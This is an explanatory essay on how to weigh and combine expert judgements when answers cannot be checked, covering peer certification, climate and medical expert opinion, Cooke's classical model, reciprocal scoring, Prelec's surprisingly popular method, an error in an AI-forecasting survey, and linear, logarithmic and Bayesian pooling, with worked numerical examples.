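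A listener can examine an expert's stated reasons immediately, but those reasons cannot by themselves justify the part of a verdict that goes beyond them. They might still show that the expert is careful, and careful people may make better judgements in general, though a fluent expert can seem careful without being so.

### When experts certify experts

Other members of a field usually decide who in it is well trained and whose agreement counts. Nguyen takes an example from the philosopher Elijah Millgram. A university dean cannot judge a job candidate in an unfamiliar subject, so the dean relies on the department. Members of the department often don't read the candidate's work closely either. They count peer-reviewed papers, which leaves the judgement to a few specialists in the candidate's own area.

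This arrangement works well if those specialists know what they are doing, but it would look the same if they did not. Astrologers can train students, examine them and praise each other's work. If a field without real expertise certifies its members as readily as a field with it, the certificates provide almost no evidence that the members know anything. Once evidence from outside the field has shown that they do, the certificates can help to identify the better members.

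Mark Tonelli, an intensive care doctor, relies on this kind of certification in *Integrating clinical research into clinical decision making* (2011). He cites an American study in which doctors had to explain why they had departed from treatment guidelines for conditions such as diabetes and heart failure. Other doctors reviewed the explanations and judged only 3 percent of the departures inappropriate. Tonelli takes this as evidence that doctors judge such cases well. The result shows that doctors agree about when to ignore a guideline, but they would also agree if they shared a bad habit. Comparing what happened to the patients would have been a better test.

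Nguyen thinks listeners are most at risk of carrying their own mistakes into their choice of adviser on cognitive islands, subjects where they have only their own judgement to go on. A Ku Klux Klan member who sincerely wants moral advice will probably pick an adviser who makes him worse. Nguyen still thinks advice on such subjects can be useful, because a person with fairly good moral sense can choose an adviser who improves it further. But both people may feel equally sure that they have chosen well.

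### No record, no weight

A sceptic may respond that we should give no weight to an expert who has no record. Cummins's argument about philosophers' intuitions leads towards this rule. He says we could check intuitions only against some independent source of answers, such as a complete theory of the subject. But anyone who had that theory would have no use for intuition, which can therefore be calibrated "only when it is not needed". The same seems true of an expert's forecast for the year 2100, which nobody will need by the time anyone can score it.

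Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to lead to the truth, even if nobody has verified that it does. An expert may be accurate before anybody has tested her, just as a thermometer may be. Irikefe adds that the sceptic's standard would rule out too much, because if we could trust only what we had checked against an already certified source, we could never begin to trust our eyes. An eye specialist tests a patient's sight with a chart, but she reads the chart with her own eyes, which somebody else has tested in the same way.

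Irikefe considers the reply that touch can check sight, and answers that nobody has shown that touch is reliable either. That is true, but sight and touch could disagree about thousands of objects every day and hardly ever do, which would be very unlikely if either were unreliable. An unexplained forecast for 2100 has had no such chance to conflict with anything.

The reliabilist is right that an untested expert may be reliable. A listener, however, has to decide how likely that is. Suppose that an expert is either skilled, and right 90 percent of the time, or guessing, and right half the time. If q is the probability that she is skilled, then the likelihood ratio of her yes is

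(0.9q + 0.5(1 − q)) / (0.1q + 0.5(1 − q))

| Chance that she is skilled (q) | Likelihood ratio of her yes | Listener's probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 50% |
| 20% | 1.4 | 58% |
| 50% | 2.3 | 70% |
| 80% | 4.6 | 82% |
| 100% | 9.0 | 90% |

The sceptic's rule treats q, the chance that the expert is skilled, as zero. That is too strict if there is any real chance that she is, but a listener who puts q at 20 percent should move only from 50 to 58 percent. The rule would be exactly right if she were as likely to be systematically wrong, with 90 percent of her answers false, as to be skilled, because her yes would then be no evidence either way. This is a real possibility where experts share an ideology or a financial interest in the answer.

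The reliabilist's argument does not supply a value for q, but a listener can estimate it roughly from experts who did similar work and whose accuracy was eventually tested. If most of them proved to be skilled, q should be high even for an expert with no record of her own. People who forecast political events several years ahead have mostly done badly, so someone who forecasts them decades ahead should start with a low q. Good training, independent agreement and a judgement that has survived checks on its consequences can raise q.

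### Expert judgement in climate science

Climate scientists use judgement at almost every stage of their work. Their models cannot represent processes below a certain size, so modellers choose simplified substitutes and adjust uncertain settings until the output matches selected observations. Majszak and Jebeile argue that scientists in effect treat expert judgement as superior to the models, because they use it to correct the models' output.

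The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, made such a correction in its 2013 report. For a scenario in which emissions keep rising through the century, the scientists fitted a bell curve to leading models' projections of warming by 2100. The middle 90 percent of the curve ran from 2.6 to 4.8°C above late twentieth-century temperatures. The IPCC calls a range "very likely" when it has more than a 90 percent chance of containing the truth, but it called this one only "likely", which means at least 66 percent.

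The report gives reasons for the change. The models share simplifications and limits on computing power, and modellers adjust them all to match the twentieth-century climate, so they may all be wrong in the same direction. Thompson and colleagues calculate that the downgrade can add up to 24 percentage points to the probability that warming will fall outside the range. If we keep the bell shape and the midpoint of 3.7°C, and take "likely" to mean exactly 66 percent, the curve has to be about 1.7 times as wide. Its middle 90 percent then runs from 1.8 to 5.6°C.

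Nobody can test this judgement before 2100, or even then unless emissions follow the scenario. The stated reasons support some downgrade, since anyone can confirm that the models share features, but do not show why the figure should be 66 percent instead of 50 or 80. The choice of 66 percent rests on the authors' judgement, which they settled in informal discussions while writing and revising the report.

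Thompson and colleagues think that planners who need local forecasts should expect corrections at least as large, because models predict regional rainfall less reliably than global temperature. Britain's high-speed railway, for example, needed tunnels that would not overheat in the summers of the late twenty-first century. For such decisions, Thompson and colleagues recommend structured expert elicitation, in which interviewers question specialists according to a fixed procedure and publish the questions and the anonymised answers. When the Dutch ministry used this method for its toxic chemicals, its researchers interviewed 27 toxicologists, about five for each chemical, and gave more weight to those who did well on test questions with known answers.

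One objection is that such a procedure is too subjective for public policy. Thompson and colleagues reply that modellers already make subjective choices, and that the IPCC's informal discussions do little to stop people deferring to high-status colleagues. This is a good argument for recording judgements openly, but openness alone doesn't make them accurate. Thompson and colleagues accept that structured elicitation cannot guarantee trustworthy answers.

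Majszak and Jebeile base their case for trust on the individual scientist. They say that a scientist's reasoning from evidence to judgement is partly hidden because it involves tacit knowledge, personal intuition and values. They quote a study of a possible collapse in Atlantic Ocean circulation, in which experts drew on "knowledge that is not explicit in the formal literature", which is a claim to residual information. Since outsiders cannot inspect this reasoning, they would look at whether the scientist has made successful judgements before. By "successful" they mean that the judgement gave a relevant answer, in line with what the scientist knew, to a question the evidence left open, not that it was true.

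A scientist could always meet that standard and still be wrong every time. Majszak and Jebeile's reason for it is that colleagues consult a specialist partly for a distinctive way of looking at a problem, and a perspective can be useful without being correct. That may justify asking the specialist, but it cannot justify accepting her probability. For that we need judgements that turned out true, and climate science will have some. In 2018, for example, the IPCC said that warming was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at its current rate. Majszak and Jebeile note that, except in work on tipping points, scientists seldom record how they reached such judgements. Better records would at least let later scientists compare those judgements with what happened, once the predicted dates have passed.

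### Is a doctor's opinion evidence?

People in medicine have argued over whether expert opinion is evidence at all. The movement for evidence-based medicine began in 1992 with an article that played down intuition and unsystematic experience in favour of clinical research. David Sackett, one of the movement's leaders, complained that experts' opinions have "greater persuasive power than they deserve" (JBI, *Evidence from expert opinion*). Wieten (2018), in *Expertise in evidence-based medicine*, reports that its members still joke about guidelines written by the GOBSAT method, short for good old boys sitting around a table. The movement's pyramid of evidence puts randomised trials at or near the top and expert opinion at the bottom.

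Tonelli rejects the pyramid that ranks kinds of medical evidence. He argued in *In defense of expert opinion* (1999) that experience with patients is a different kind of knowledge from research, and later that neither can be ranked above the other. A trial shows how a treatment affects patients on average, but a doctor has to decide about one patient, who may also have other diseases. A doctor who has treated hundreds of similar patients can judge whether this one is enough like those in the trial for its result to apply. Tonelli accepts that experience is prone to bias and can mislead doctors about what works.

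Schünemann and colleagues think that both the pyramid and its critics confuse evidence with opinion. If a surgeon says that she operated on 100 men with prostate cancer and none of them died of it, that is evidence, but her claim that the operation is effective is an opinion, which the evidence may not support. If only 2 percent of such men would have died of the cancer over the same period without surgery, there would be a 13 percent chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) that none of the 100 would have died of it without the operation.

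They would therefore collect experts' observations on standard forms, assess them the same way as research, and give them to the whole guideline panel before it meets. When the World Health Organization prepared advice on who should treat early changes in the cervix, panel members pointed out that junior doctors in some countries earned less than nurses. The organisers asked them to set out what they knew about salaries so that everyone had the same information.

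This procedure works well for the database expert, whose advantage can be written down and shared, and it may recover a good deal of knowledge of this kind. *What does expert opinion in guidelines mean?* examined 69 sets of guidelines, whose writers had labelled 907 of 2,390 recommendations as expert opinion. They did not explain the label for 91 percent of those. The evidence they cited came most often from studies of a different question, so some of what they called opinion was extrapolated from research that a reader could have checked.

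The analyst expert is harder to remove, because somebody still has to decide what the surgeon's 100 cases show once she has reported them. Schünemann and colleagues give that task to the panel, but its members are mostly experts too, and nobody has tested their interpretation either. Djulbegovic and Guyatt (2019), in *Evidence vs Consensus in Clinical Practice Guidelines*, say that contrasting evidence-based guidelines with consensus-based ones is misleading, because both need consensus. Panel members can agree on how many weeks a course of chemotherapy adds to life and still have to judge whether those weeks are worth the side effects.

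Tonelli's position has a different weakness. Science-Based Medicine's *CAM and Evidenced Based Medicine* accuses him of making room for alternative medicine, and quotes a passage suggesting that mainstream doctors should perhaps stop demanding that such treatments be evidence-based in the usual narrow sense. The passage does ask alternative practitioners for a coherent method of their own, but healers who claim to feel a patient's qi, or life energy, can already offer long training, broad agreement and a coherent theory. They lack success that people outside their tradition can see.

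Doctors could try to show such success. Nobody can check whether departing from a guideline helped a particular patient, but a hospital could randomly assign some patients to doctors who must follow the guideline and others to doctors who may depart from it. If the second group did better, that would be evidence for the doctors' judgement. Very rare conditions have too few patients for this method. Schünemann and colleagues describe a panel that considered one such condition, catastrophic antiphospholipid syndrome. It asked specialists how many cases they had seen and how well each treatment had seemed to work. The panel used the answers, and rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

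## Weighting experts without an answer key

When several experts answer a question whose answer nobody can check, weighting them equally is easy to defend but ignores any differences in skill. To find those differences, researchers either test the experts on other questions with known answers or compare the experts' answers with one another.

### Cooke's classical model

In 1991 Roger Cooke published the classical model, the best-known method of testing experts. Analysts have since used it for questions about melting ice sheets, volcanoes and food poisoning. Before the real question, each expert answers seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the expert does not. For each seed question, she gives three values. She thinks the true value has a 5 percent chance of being below the lowest, a 50 percent chance of being below the middle one and a 95 percent chance of being below the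 highest.

The three values divide the scale into four bins. If she is well calibrated, about 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true values should fall into them. With N seeds, let pₖ be the expected share in bin k and sₖ the actual share. Calleo (2026) gives the formulas in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*.

T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ)

calibration score = P(χ² with 3 degrees of freedom ≥ T)

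T is zero if the shares match perfectly and grows as they diverge. An empty bin adds nothing to the sum. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the model also scores how much she narrows things down. The analyst sets a full range for each seed, which covers every expert's values and the true one, plus a margin of 10 percent at each end. If bin k takes up a share rₖ of that range, then

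information score = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ), averaged over the seeds

weight ∝ calibration score × information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off

The analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seeds.

Suppose Ida, Max and Rose answer ten seed questions, each with a full range from 0 to 100. All three always give 50 as their middle value, but they differ in how far apart they put their low and high values.

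| Expert | Lowest and highest values | True values in the four bins | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | 20 and 80 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.187 | 61% |
| Max | 40 and 60 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.116 | 38% |
| Rose | 45 and 55 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 1% |

Rose is nearly eight times as informative as Ida, but Ida's calibration score is more than 450 times Rose's, so Rose gets almost no weight. A cut-off of 0.05 would remove her altogether. The gaps are wider in real panels. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) found that across 33 studies the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst's.

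Most experts do badly on this test. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the experts in the same 33 studies were statistically accurate. Calleo recalculated the scores of 453 experts from 45 mostly older studies and found that 75 percent scored below 0.05, the conventional threshold for rejecting the hypothesis that an expert is well calibrated.

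The weights only measure how experts compare with each other, so an expert can get a high weight even when the whole panel does badly. In a study of political violence, all 15 experts scored below 0.001 for calibration, yet the model gave one of them 98 percent of the weight.

### Whether the weights work on new questions

When Colson and Cooke tested combined forecasts on the same seed questions used to set the weights, performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of their 33 studies. This is a poor test, and *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects to earlier comparisons of this kind because they used the same questions twice and judged the winner by the classical model's own formula.

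Robert Clemen proposed a stricter test. He removed one seed, worked out the weights from the others, used them to predict the missing answer, and repeated this for each seed. Across 14 studies, performance weights did better in nine. A fair coin would land heads at least nine times in 14 about 21 percent of the time, so this was not good evidence that the weights helped. Lin and Cheng later ran the same test on larger collections. Performance weights did significantly better across 28 studies, but the advantage disappeared when the collection grew to 40 studies.

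Cooke replied that removing one seed at a time is biased against performance weights. For example, suppose one expert gives a coin an 80 percent chance of heads and another gives it 20 percent. After five heads and five tails, they have done equally well, so they get equal weights and the combined forecast is 50 percent. If the tester removes a tail, the remaining nine tosses favour the expert who expects heads by four to one. The combined forecast for tails drops to 32 percent, and the tester scores it on the removed tail. When this is repeated for all ten tosses, the forecasts give the actual results a probability nearly a hundred times lower than they would have with no toss removed.

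The example works because the two experts are exactly tied. With seven heads in the ten tosses, the same procedure would have made the forecast look only about 8 percent worse. The weights are also unstable, since leaving out a single toss moved the combined forecast by 18 percentage points. An analyst with only ten seed questions will face the same instability when she applies the weights to the real question.

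Later tests split the seeds into a training set, which determines the weights, and a test set. Eggstaff and colleagues tried nearly every possible split in 62 studies and found that performance weights did significantly better. Colson and Cooke ran the same program on their 33 studies and focused on splits that put 80 percent of the seeds in the training set. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand.

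Performance weighting's advantage in the combined score came from narrower ranges. On new questions, its forecasts were about twice as informative as equally weighted ones, but their calibration score was only about 75 percent as high. Colson and Cooke consider this loss small because calibration scores usually vary by several orders of magnitude. But when a study has ten seed questions and uses 80 percent of them to set the weights, only two are left for testing, too few to show whether the narrower ranges are too narrow. In one study, about San Diego, performance weighting did worse than equal weighting at every size of training set.

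Calleo's simulations used a different score for the new questions. Weighting by performance without a cut-off reduced the error to between 81 and 87 percent of the error under equal weights. With the optimised cut-off, which put nearly all the weight on one or two experts, the figure was between 94 and 101 percent. The experts were artificial, but the comparison suggests that an analyst should use the scores to shift weight between experts without trying to find the single best one.

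### From the seeds to the real question

Performance weights help only if skill on the seeds carries over to the real question. Analysts therefore try to choose seeds that resemble the real question, but such seeds also tend to resemble each other. In the study of political violence, eight of the 21 seeds were the numbers of terrorist attacks in different regions in 2016. If attacks had unexpectedly risen everywhere that year, all eight answers would have been high.

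The calibration formula assumes that the seeds are independent. Suppose a single event pushes all ten true values above an expert's middle estimates, nine of them inside her ranges and one above. Her ranges contain 90 percent of the answers, as they should, but her calibration score is 0.003. In Calleo's simulations, shared causes like this led the usual test to reject up to 68 percent of well-calibrated experts. In three real studies, he estimates that 18 to 21 seeds carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Correcting the scores for this did not improve the simulated forecasts, because the uncorrected scores still gave less weight to the miscalibrated experts.

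Seeds about AI could easily have the same flaw. Seeds that asked experts to predict scores on AI tests would mostly measure whether they had foreseen the general improvement in language models, as the four AI results in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did.

For risks many decades away, nobody knows which seed questions would be suitable. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a field with slow feedback and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". In the tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with estimates of risk by 2100, so weighting by that accuracy would have left the group's average estimate of those risks almost unchanged. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue that better forecasting would be worth having even if it improved forecasts only one to five years ahead.

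### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Reciprocal scoring needs no seed questions when the experts make their forecasts. The organiser recruits people with good forecasting records, divides them into two separate groups, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) developed the method for questions such as how many deaths a policy would prevent.

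The hope is that the best way to predict what a careful group will say is to work out the right answer. A forecaster who cares both about the truth and about the prize should submit

f = (a·t + b·m)/(a + b)

where t is her own best estimate, m is what she expects the other group's median to be, and a and b are how much she cares about the truth and the prize. If she has no reason to think the others will see things differently, m equals t and she should report what she believes. If she believes 60 percent, expects them to say 20 and cares equally about both, she should report 40. If she cares only about the prize, she should report 20.

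The groups could also agree on an answer that takes little effort. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize if all three give the same number. They could say zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Once all three choose zero, nobody gains by changing. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, and expect that anyone who does it will reach the same figure, their best choice is to do it too. The method therefore depends on choosing forecasters known for their effort.

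Karger and colleagues tested it on questions that would soon have answers. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned each person to be told that five $100 bonuses would go to the people closest to the real outcomes, to the people closest to a panel of superforecasters, or to winners drawn by lot. The table gives each group's median error, measured in standard deviations from the lottery group's average error, so lower numbers are better.

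| What earned the bonus | People | Error of the central forecast | Error of the whole stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Matching the superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Matching the outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Matching the outcomes (superforecasters) | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People who tried to match the superforecasters did as well on the central forecast as people who tried to match the facts, but slightly worse on the whole range (p = 0.03). Both groups did better than people who earned nothing for accuracy.

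This is good evidence that predicting other people can motivate as much care as predicting the world. It is weaker evidence about questions whose answers can't yet be checked, because the superforecasters themselves could win money by matching the real outcomes. That incentive tied their forecasts to the facts, and no panel forecasting 2100 can have it.

The researchers also used the method on a problem that could not be settled. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, and how many would die if the government immediately adopted each of 13 policies or packages of policies. The teams could not communicate, but the correlation between their rankings of the policies was 0.83. Both teams thought highly of a package that combined a mask mandate, mass production of masks and a three-week stay-at-home order. Across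 all the forecasters, this package was estimated to save the most lives, more than 40,000 in 2020.

The teams agreed with each other but forecast too few deaths. Their median forecast for deaths without new policies was 280,000 in 2020, and the total was just under 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, and nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. These errors don't refute the ranking of policies, but they show that separate groups of good forecasters can be wrong in the same direction. Later research supported some of the ranking, such as the small benefit of banning gatherings of more than 50 people, but often found weaker effects for stay-at-home orders. Karger and colleagues point out that the order in their question was stricter than most that American states had adopted.

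### The capital of Pennsylvania

Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, but many people believe it is Philadelphia, because Philadelphia is a large and famous city. A majority vote may get the answer wrong, and people who know the right answer know that others will make this mistake. Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy found a way to use what these people know about others' mistakes in *A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem* (2017). Everyone says whether Philadelphia is the capital and predicts what share of people will say yes. The organiser then picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which the researchers call the surprisingly popular answer.

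Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 people say yes and 40 say no. On average, those who say yes predict that 78 percent of people will say yes, and those who say no predict that 66 percent will. The average prediction across the whole group is 0.6 × 78 + 0.4 × 66 ≈ 73 percent for yes, which leaves 27 percent for no. No actually got 40 percent, more than predicted, so it is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct.

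The predictions in this example follow from a simple model. In it, 90 percent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60 percent would say yes if it were not. Everyone knows both figures and starts out thinking the two cases equally likely. Someone who remembers Philadelphia as the capital should then give it a 60 percent chance, since 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6, and should predict a yes vote of 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78 percent. Someone who remembers that it is not the capital should give it a 20 percent chance and predict 66 percent. Anyone who is less than certain will predict a figure between 60 and 90 percent. Because Philadelphia is not the capital, the actual yes vote is 60 percent, which is lower than all of these predictions.

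Prelec had already used the same idea to reward honesty. In *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), he proposed paying people for answers that turn out to be surprisingly common. If xₖ is the share who give answer k, yₖ is the geometric mean of everybody's predictions for that share, and zₖ is one person's own prediction, her score is

ln(xₖ/yₖ) for the answer she gave + Σ xₖ ln(zₖ/xₖ) over all the answers

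The first part rewards an answer for being more common than people predicted, and the second rewards an accurate prediction of the vote. The scores in the Philadelphia example are as follows.

| | Score for the answer | Score for the prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | −0.20 | −0.08 | −0.28 |
| People who say no | 0.42 | −0.01 | 0.42 |

People don't know these scores when they answer, but in this model an honest answer still has the highest expected score if everyone else is honest. A person who remembers Philadelphia as the capital can expect a score of 0.02 for answering yes and −0.33 for answering no. A person who remembers otherwise can expect 0.17 for no and −0.12 for yes. Karger and colleagues cite research in which Prelec's method made people more honest in online surveys.

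Both the rule and the score depend on people's predictions about each other. If the 40 people who know the capital assume that nearly everyone else does, they might predict that only 10 percent will say yes. The average prediction for yes then falls to 51 percent, below the 60 percent who actually say it, so yes becomes the surprisingly popular answer. In Tullis and Feder's experiments, people's own knowledge distorted their estimates of what others know, so experts might well make this mistake.

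The rule also fails if hardly anyone has the relevant knowledge. Someone who knows that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania can predict that many people will say Philadelphia. But on the effects of AI in 2040, the people who are right may not know why others disagree, so they may predict the vote no better than anyone else.

### Knowledge that nobody else shares

The simplest way to score people against each other is to reward them for giving the same answer as someone else. With the same invented numbers, a person who thinks the capital is somewhere else still expects 66 percent of people to say yes, so she nearly doubles her chance of a reward by saying yes even though she thinks it is wrong. Karger and colleagues cite a theoretical study by Waggoner and Chen, which showed that rewarding agreement brings out what everybody knows in common.

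Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, removes this temptation. The organiser treats each answer as a forecast of what another, randomly chosen person will say. He records a 34 percent chance that this person will say no if she answers no, and a 22 percent chance if she answers yes. He gives the forecast a Brier score, where lower is better. She believes the chance is 34 percent, so she can expect a score of 0.224 if she honestly answers no and 0.239 if she lies.

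This works only if the organiser already knows how people's beliefs are related. He used that knowledge to turn her answer into 34 percent. The incentive is also small, and people can defeat it by colluding. If everybody agreed to say yes whatever they believed, each would score 0.05, much better than any of them could expect from answering honestly.

Suppose one expert in a group of 100 has noticed something that her colleagues have not, and gives an answer that nobody else gives. Reciprocal scoring rewards her for leaving it out. In Prelec's method, her score depends on what her colleagues expect. If they predict, on average, that 0.5 percent of the group will give her answer, the actual 1 percent is surprisingly common and she scores ln 2, or 0.69. If they predict 5 percent, she scores −1.61 for the same answer. Peer prediction can reward her only if what she knows changes what she should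 expect others to say and the organiser has allowed for that. If her discovery has no connection with anyone else's answers, comparing answers cannot show that it is real.

Karger and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest large teams that share information. Their example is a forecaster who has read a useful article in an uncommon language. If each of the 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 percent chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent, so she should use what she read. This works well for knowledge that someone else could look up, but it does not help a nurse whose sense that an infant is ill comes from years of practice. Even a large team of forecasters has almost no chance of acquiring that sense during a two-week tournament.

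After the COVID-19 tournament, 19 participants answered an anonymous survey about their honesty. Twelve said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes departed from their beliefs, by about 15 percent on average. This is reassuring about generalists who had read much the same sources, but it is weaker evidence about specialists with unusual knowledge.

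Of these methods, Cooke's protects a lone expert best, because it checks her answers against the facts, not against her colleagues' answers. She can disagree with all of them and still receive most of the weight. But the seed questions have to test the ability behind her unusual answer. Ten of them might reveal that she is good at recognising infection, but not that she has seen one important document, which she could show to the panel.

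### Letting a future panel decide

Forecasters can also predict how a panel of experts will answer the question, much as the tournament asked what Nick Bostrom would say. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists.

The institute defined this as a system on commercial sale that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is not mainly physical. The system must do this on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree. If they did, the median expert expected it to happen in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

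Strictly, the 80 percent is the probability that the panel will vote that the technology has arrived. It equals the probability of the technology's arrival only if the panel is certain to recognise it when it arrives and never announces it too soon. The detailed definition reduces that problem, because panellists who disagree can at least argue about the same test.

In 2025 the institute mistakenly reported a 23 percent chance of rapid AI progress, an error that also came from confusing an event with a vote about it. Yarrow Bouchard noticed the problem, and *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous writer titotal, traced it to a confusion of three questions. The report's main text gave a probability of rapid progress, while a footnote described the probability that panellists would choose that scenario. The survey asked what share of panellists would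 choose it, as *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* had pointed out.

Even a panellist who reasons perfectly will give these questions different answers. In titotal's example, she thinks there is a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. She also thinks there is a 90 percent chance that most of the panel will choose the rapid scenario if progress is rapid, and a 20 percent chance if it is not. Her probability that most of the panel will choose the rapid scenario is then 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20 = 36 percent.

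For the survey question, she must predict shares of the vote. Suppose she expects 90 percent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario if progress is rapid and 20 percent to choose it otherwise. Because the institute scores answers by squared error, her best answer is the average of the two, weighted by how likely she thinks each case is, which is again 36 percent. If the institute used absolute error, her best answer would be 20 percent, the share she expects in the more likely case.

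The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23 percent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question on the grounds that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a vote would still allow the forecasts to be scored. Ezra Karger, a researcher at the institute, added that the question is useful even for a panellist who will call progress rapid whatever happens, because it reveals what that person expects the other panellists to say.

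titotal accepts that scoring matters, but doubts that one question can separate a person's view of AI from his view of the panel. A forecast of 50 percent could come from someone who is unsure about AI and trusts the panel completely, or from someone who thinks the panel will answer at random. The respondents may not have understood the question either. It came with three and a half pages of description, and one superforecaster said afterwards that he had misread it. Correcting the report cannot show how many others did the same.

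The institute says the error does not affect its main findings, each of which has other support. titotal agrees that the error does not discredit the whole report, but notes that only a few of the 18 questions were about AI progress in general. He suggests asking panellists how likely each scenario is, how likely the panel is to choose it, and what share of the panel would recognise it if it happened. The organisers could score only the answers about the panel, but they would also have each expert's own estimate of how likely each scenario is.

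## Combining judgements that share evidence

Someone who asks several experts for a probability usually needs to combine their answers into a single number. An average can be badly wrong even when every expert is well calibrated, because it doesn't depend on whether they relied on the same evidence.

### Two averages and a Bayesian alternative

The linear pool is the ordinary weighted average of the probabilities. With weights that add up to 1,

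p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

A weighted average of the experts' judgements suits a listener who thinks one expert is right but can't tell which. Each expert's weight is then the probability the listener gives to that expert being right.

The logarithmic pool averages the strength of opinion instead. It raises each expert's odds to the power of that expert's weight and multiplies the results:

odds = (odds₁)^w₁ × (odds₂)^w₂ × …

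For two experts with equal weights, the odds in the logarithmic pool are the square root of the product of their odds. The Abbottabad estimates of 95 and 60 percent give 77.5 percent in the linear pool and 84 percent in the logarithmic one. The gap is much larger when one expert is nearly certain. If one expert says 30 percent and another says one in a billion, the linear pool gives 15 percent and the logarithmic pool gives 0.002 percent. If any expert says zero, the logarithmic pool gives zero, whatever the others say.

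New evidence is easier to handle with the logarithmic pool because the order of pooling and updating doesn't change the result. Suppose one expert says 20 percent, another says 0.12 percent, and both then learn of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10. The logarithmic pool gives 15 percent in either order. The linear pool gives 53 percent if the listener pools first and 36 percent if the experts update first.

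The linear pool handles categories better than the logarithmic pool. Suppose two experts each give a 50 percent chance of no flood. One gives a minor flood 40 percent and a major flood 10 percent, and the other reverses those figures. The linear pool leaves the chance of no flood at 50 percent, but the logarithmic pool, applied to the three outcomes, raises it to 56 percent.

Robert Winkler, who helped check the Chicago rain forecasts, and the decision analyst Peter Morris developed a Bayesian approach in the 1960s and 1970s. The listener treats the experts' numbers as data, much like instrument readings, and asks how likely those numbers would be if the claim were true and if it were false:

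new odds = prior odds × P(experts' numbers | true) / P(experts' numbers | false)

This method allows for experts who are biased or overconfident. If half of all such claims are true, a 90 percent rating from a well-calibrated expert has a likelihood ratio of 9. If only 75 percent of the claims she rates at 90 percent prove true, the ratio is 3. But the listener needs her own prior and an estimate of how the experts' errors are correlated.

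The table compares the methods for two well-calibrated experts who start from a prior of 10 percent and have entirely separate evidence.

| Experts' probabilities | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Bayesian answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 50% and 10% | 30% | 25% | 50% |
| 30% and 30% | 30% | 30% | 62% |
| 5% and 5% | 5% | 5% | 2.4% |

An expert who still says 10 percent has found nothing, on balance, to change the prior. His answer should not pull the combined estimate below that of a colleague who has found evidence for a higher figure, but with both averages it does.

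### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Robert Clemen's 1989 review of research on combining forecasts found that simple averages often did about as well as more elaborate methods. Part of the reason is that even the best weights reduce error only slightly, and analysts have to estimate them. Suppose two experts' errors are independent and average zero, and their squared errors average 1 for the better expert and 1.5 for the worse. The squared error of a simple average of their forecasts would then average 0.625, and the best weights would lower that to 0.6.

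| Weights on the better and the worse expert | Average squared error of the combination |
|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 1.00 |
| 60% and 40% (the best possible) | 0.60 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.625 |
| 40% and 60% | 0.70 |
| Set from their errors on ten past questions | about 0.65 |

Ideal weights improve on equal weights by only 0.025, while reversing the ideal weights does 0.075 worse than equal weights. If the errors follow a bell curve, the worse expert has a 27 percent chance of looking better over ten questions. An analyst who sets the weights from those ten results will on average do slightly worse than one who ignores them. She would need more than 20 questions to do better. Performance weights are more useful when experts differ greatly in skill and have answered enough test questions to show it.

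Shared errors also limit what any weights can achieve. If N equally good experts make errors with a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred are worth just under two. Taking the median of many forecasters helped a great deal in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, but adding more people who share the same mistake would not have removed it.

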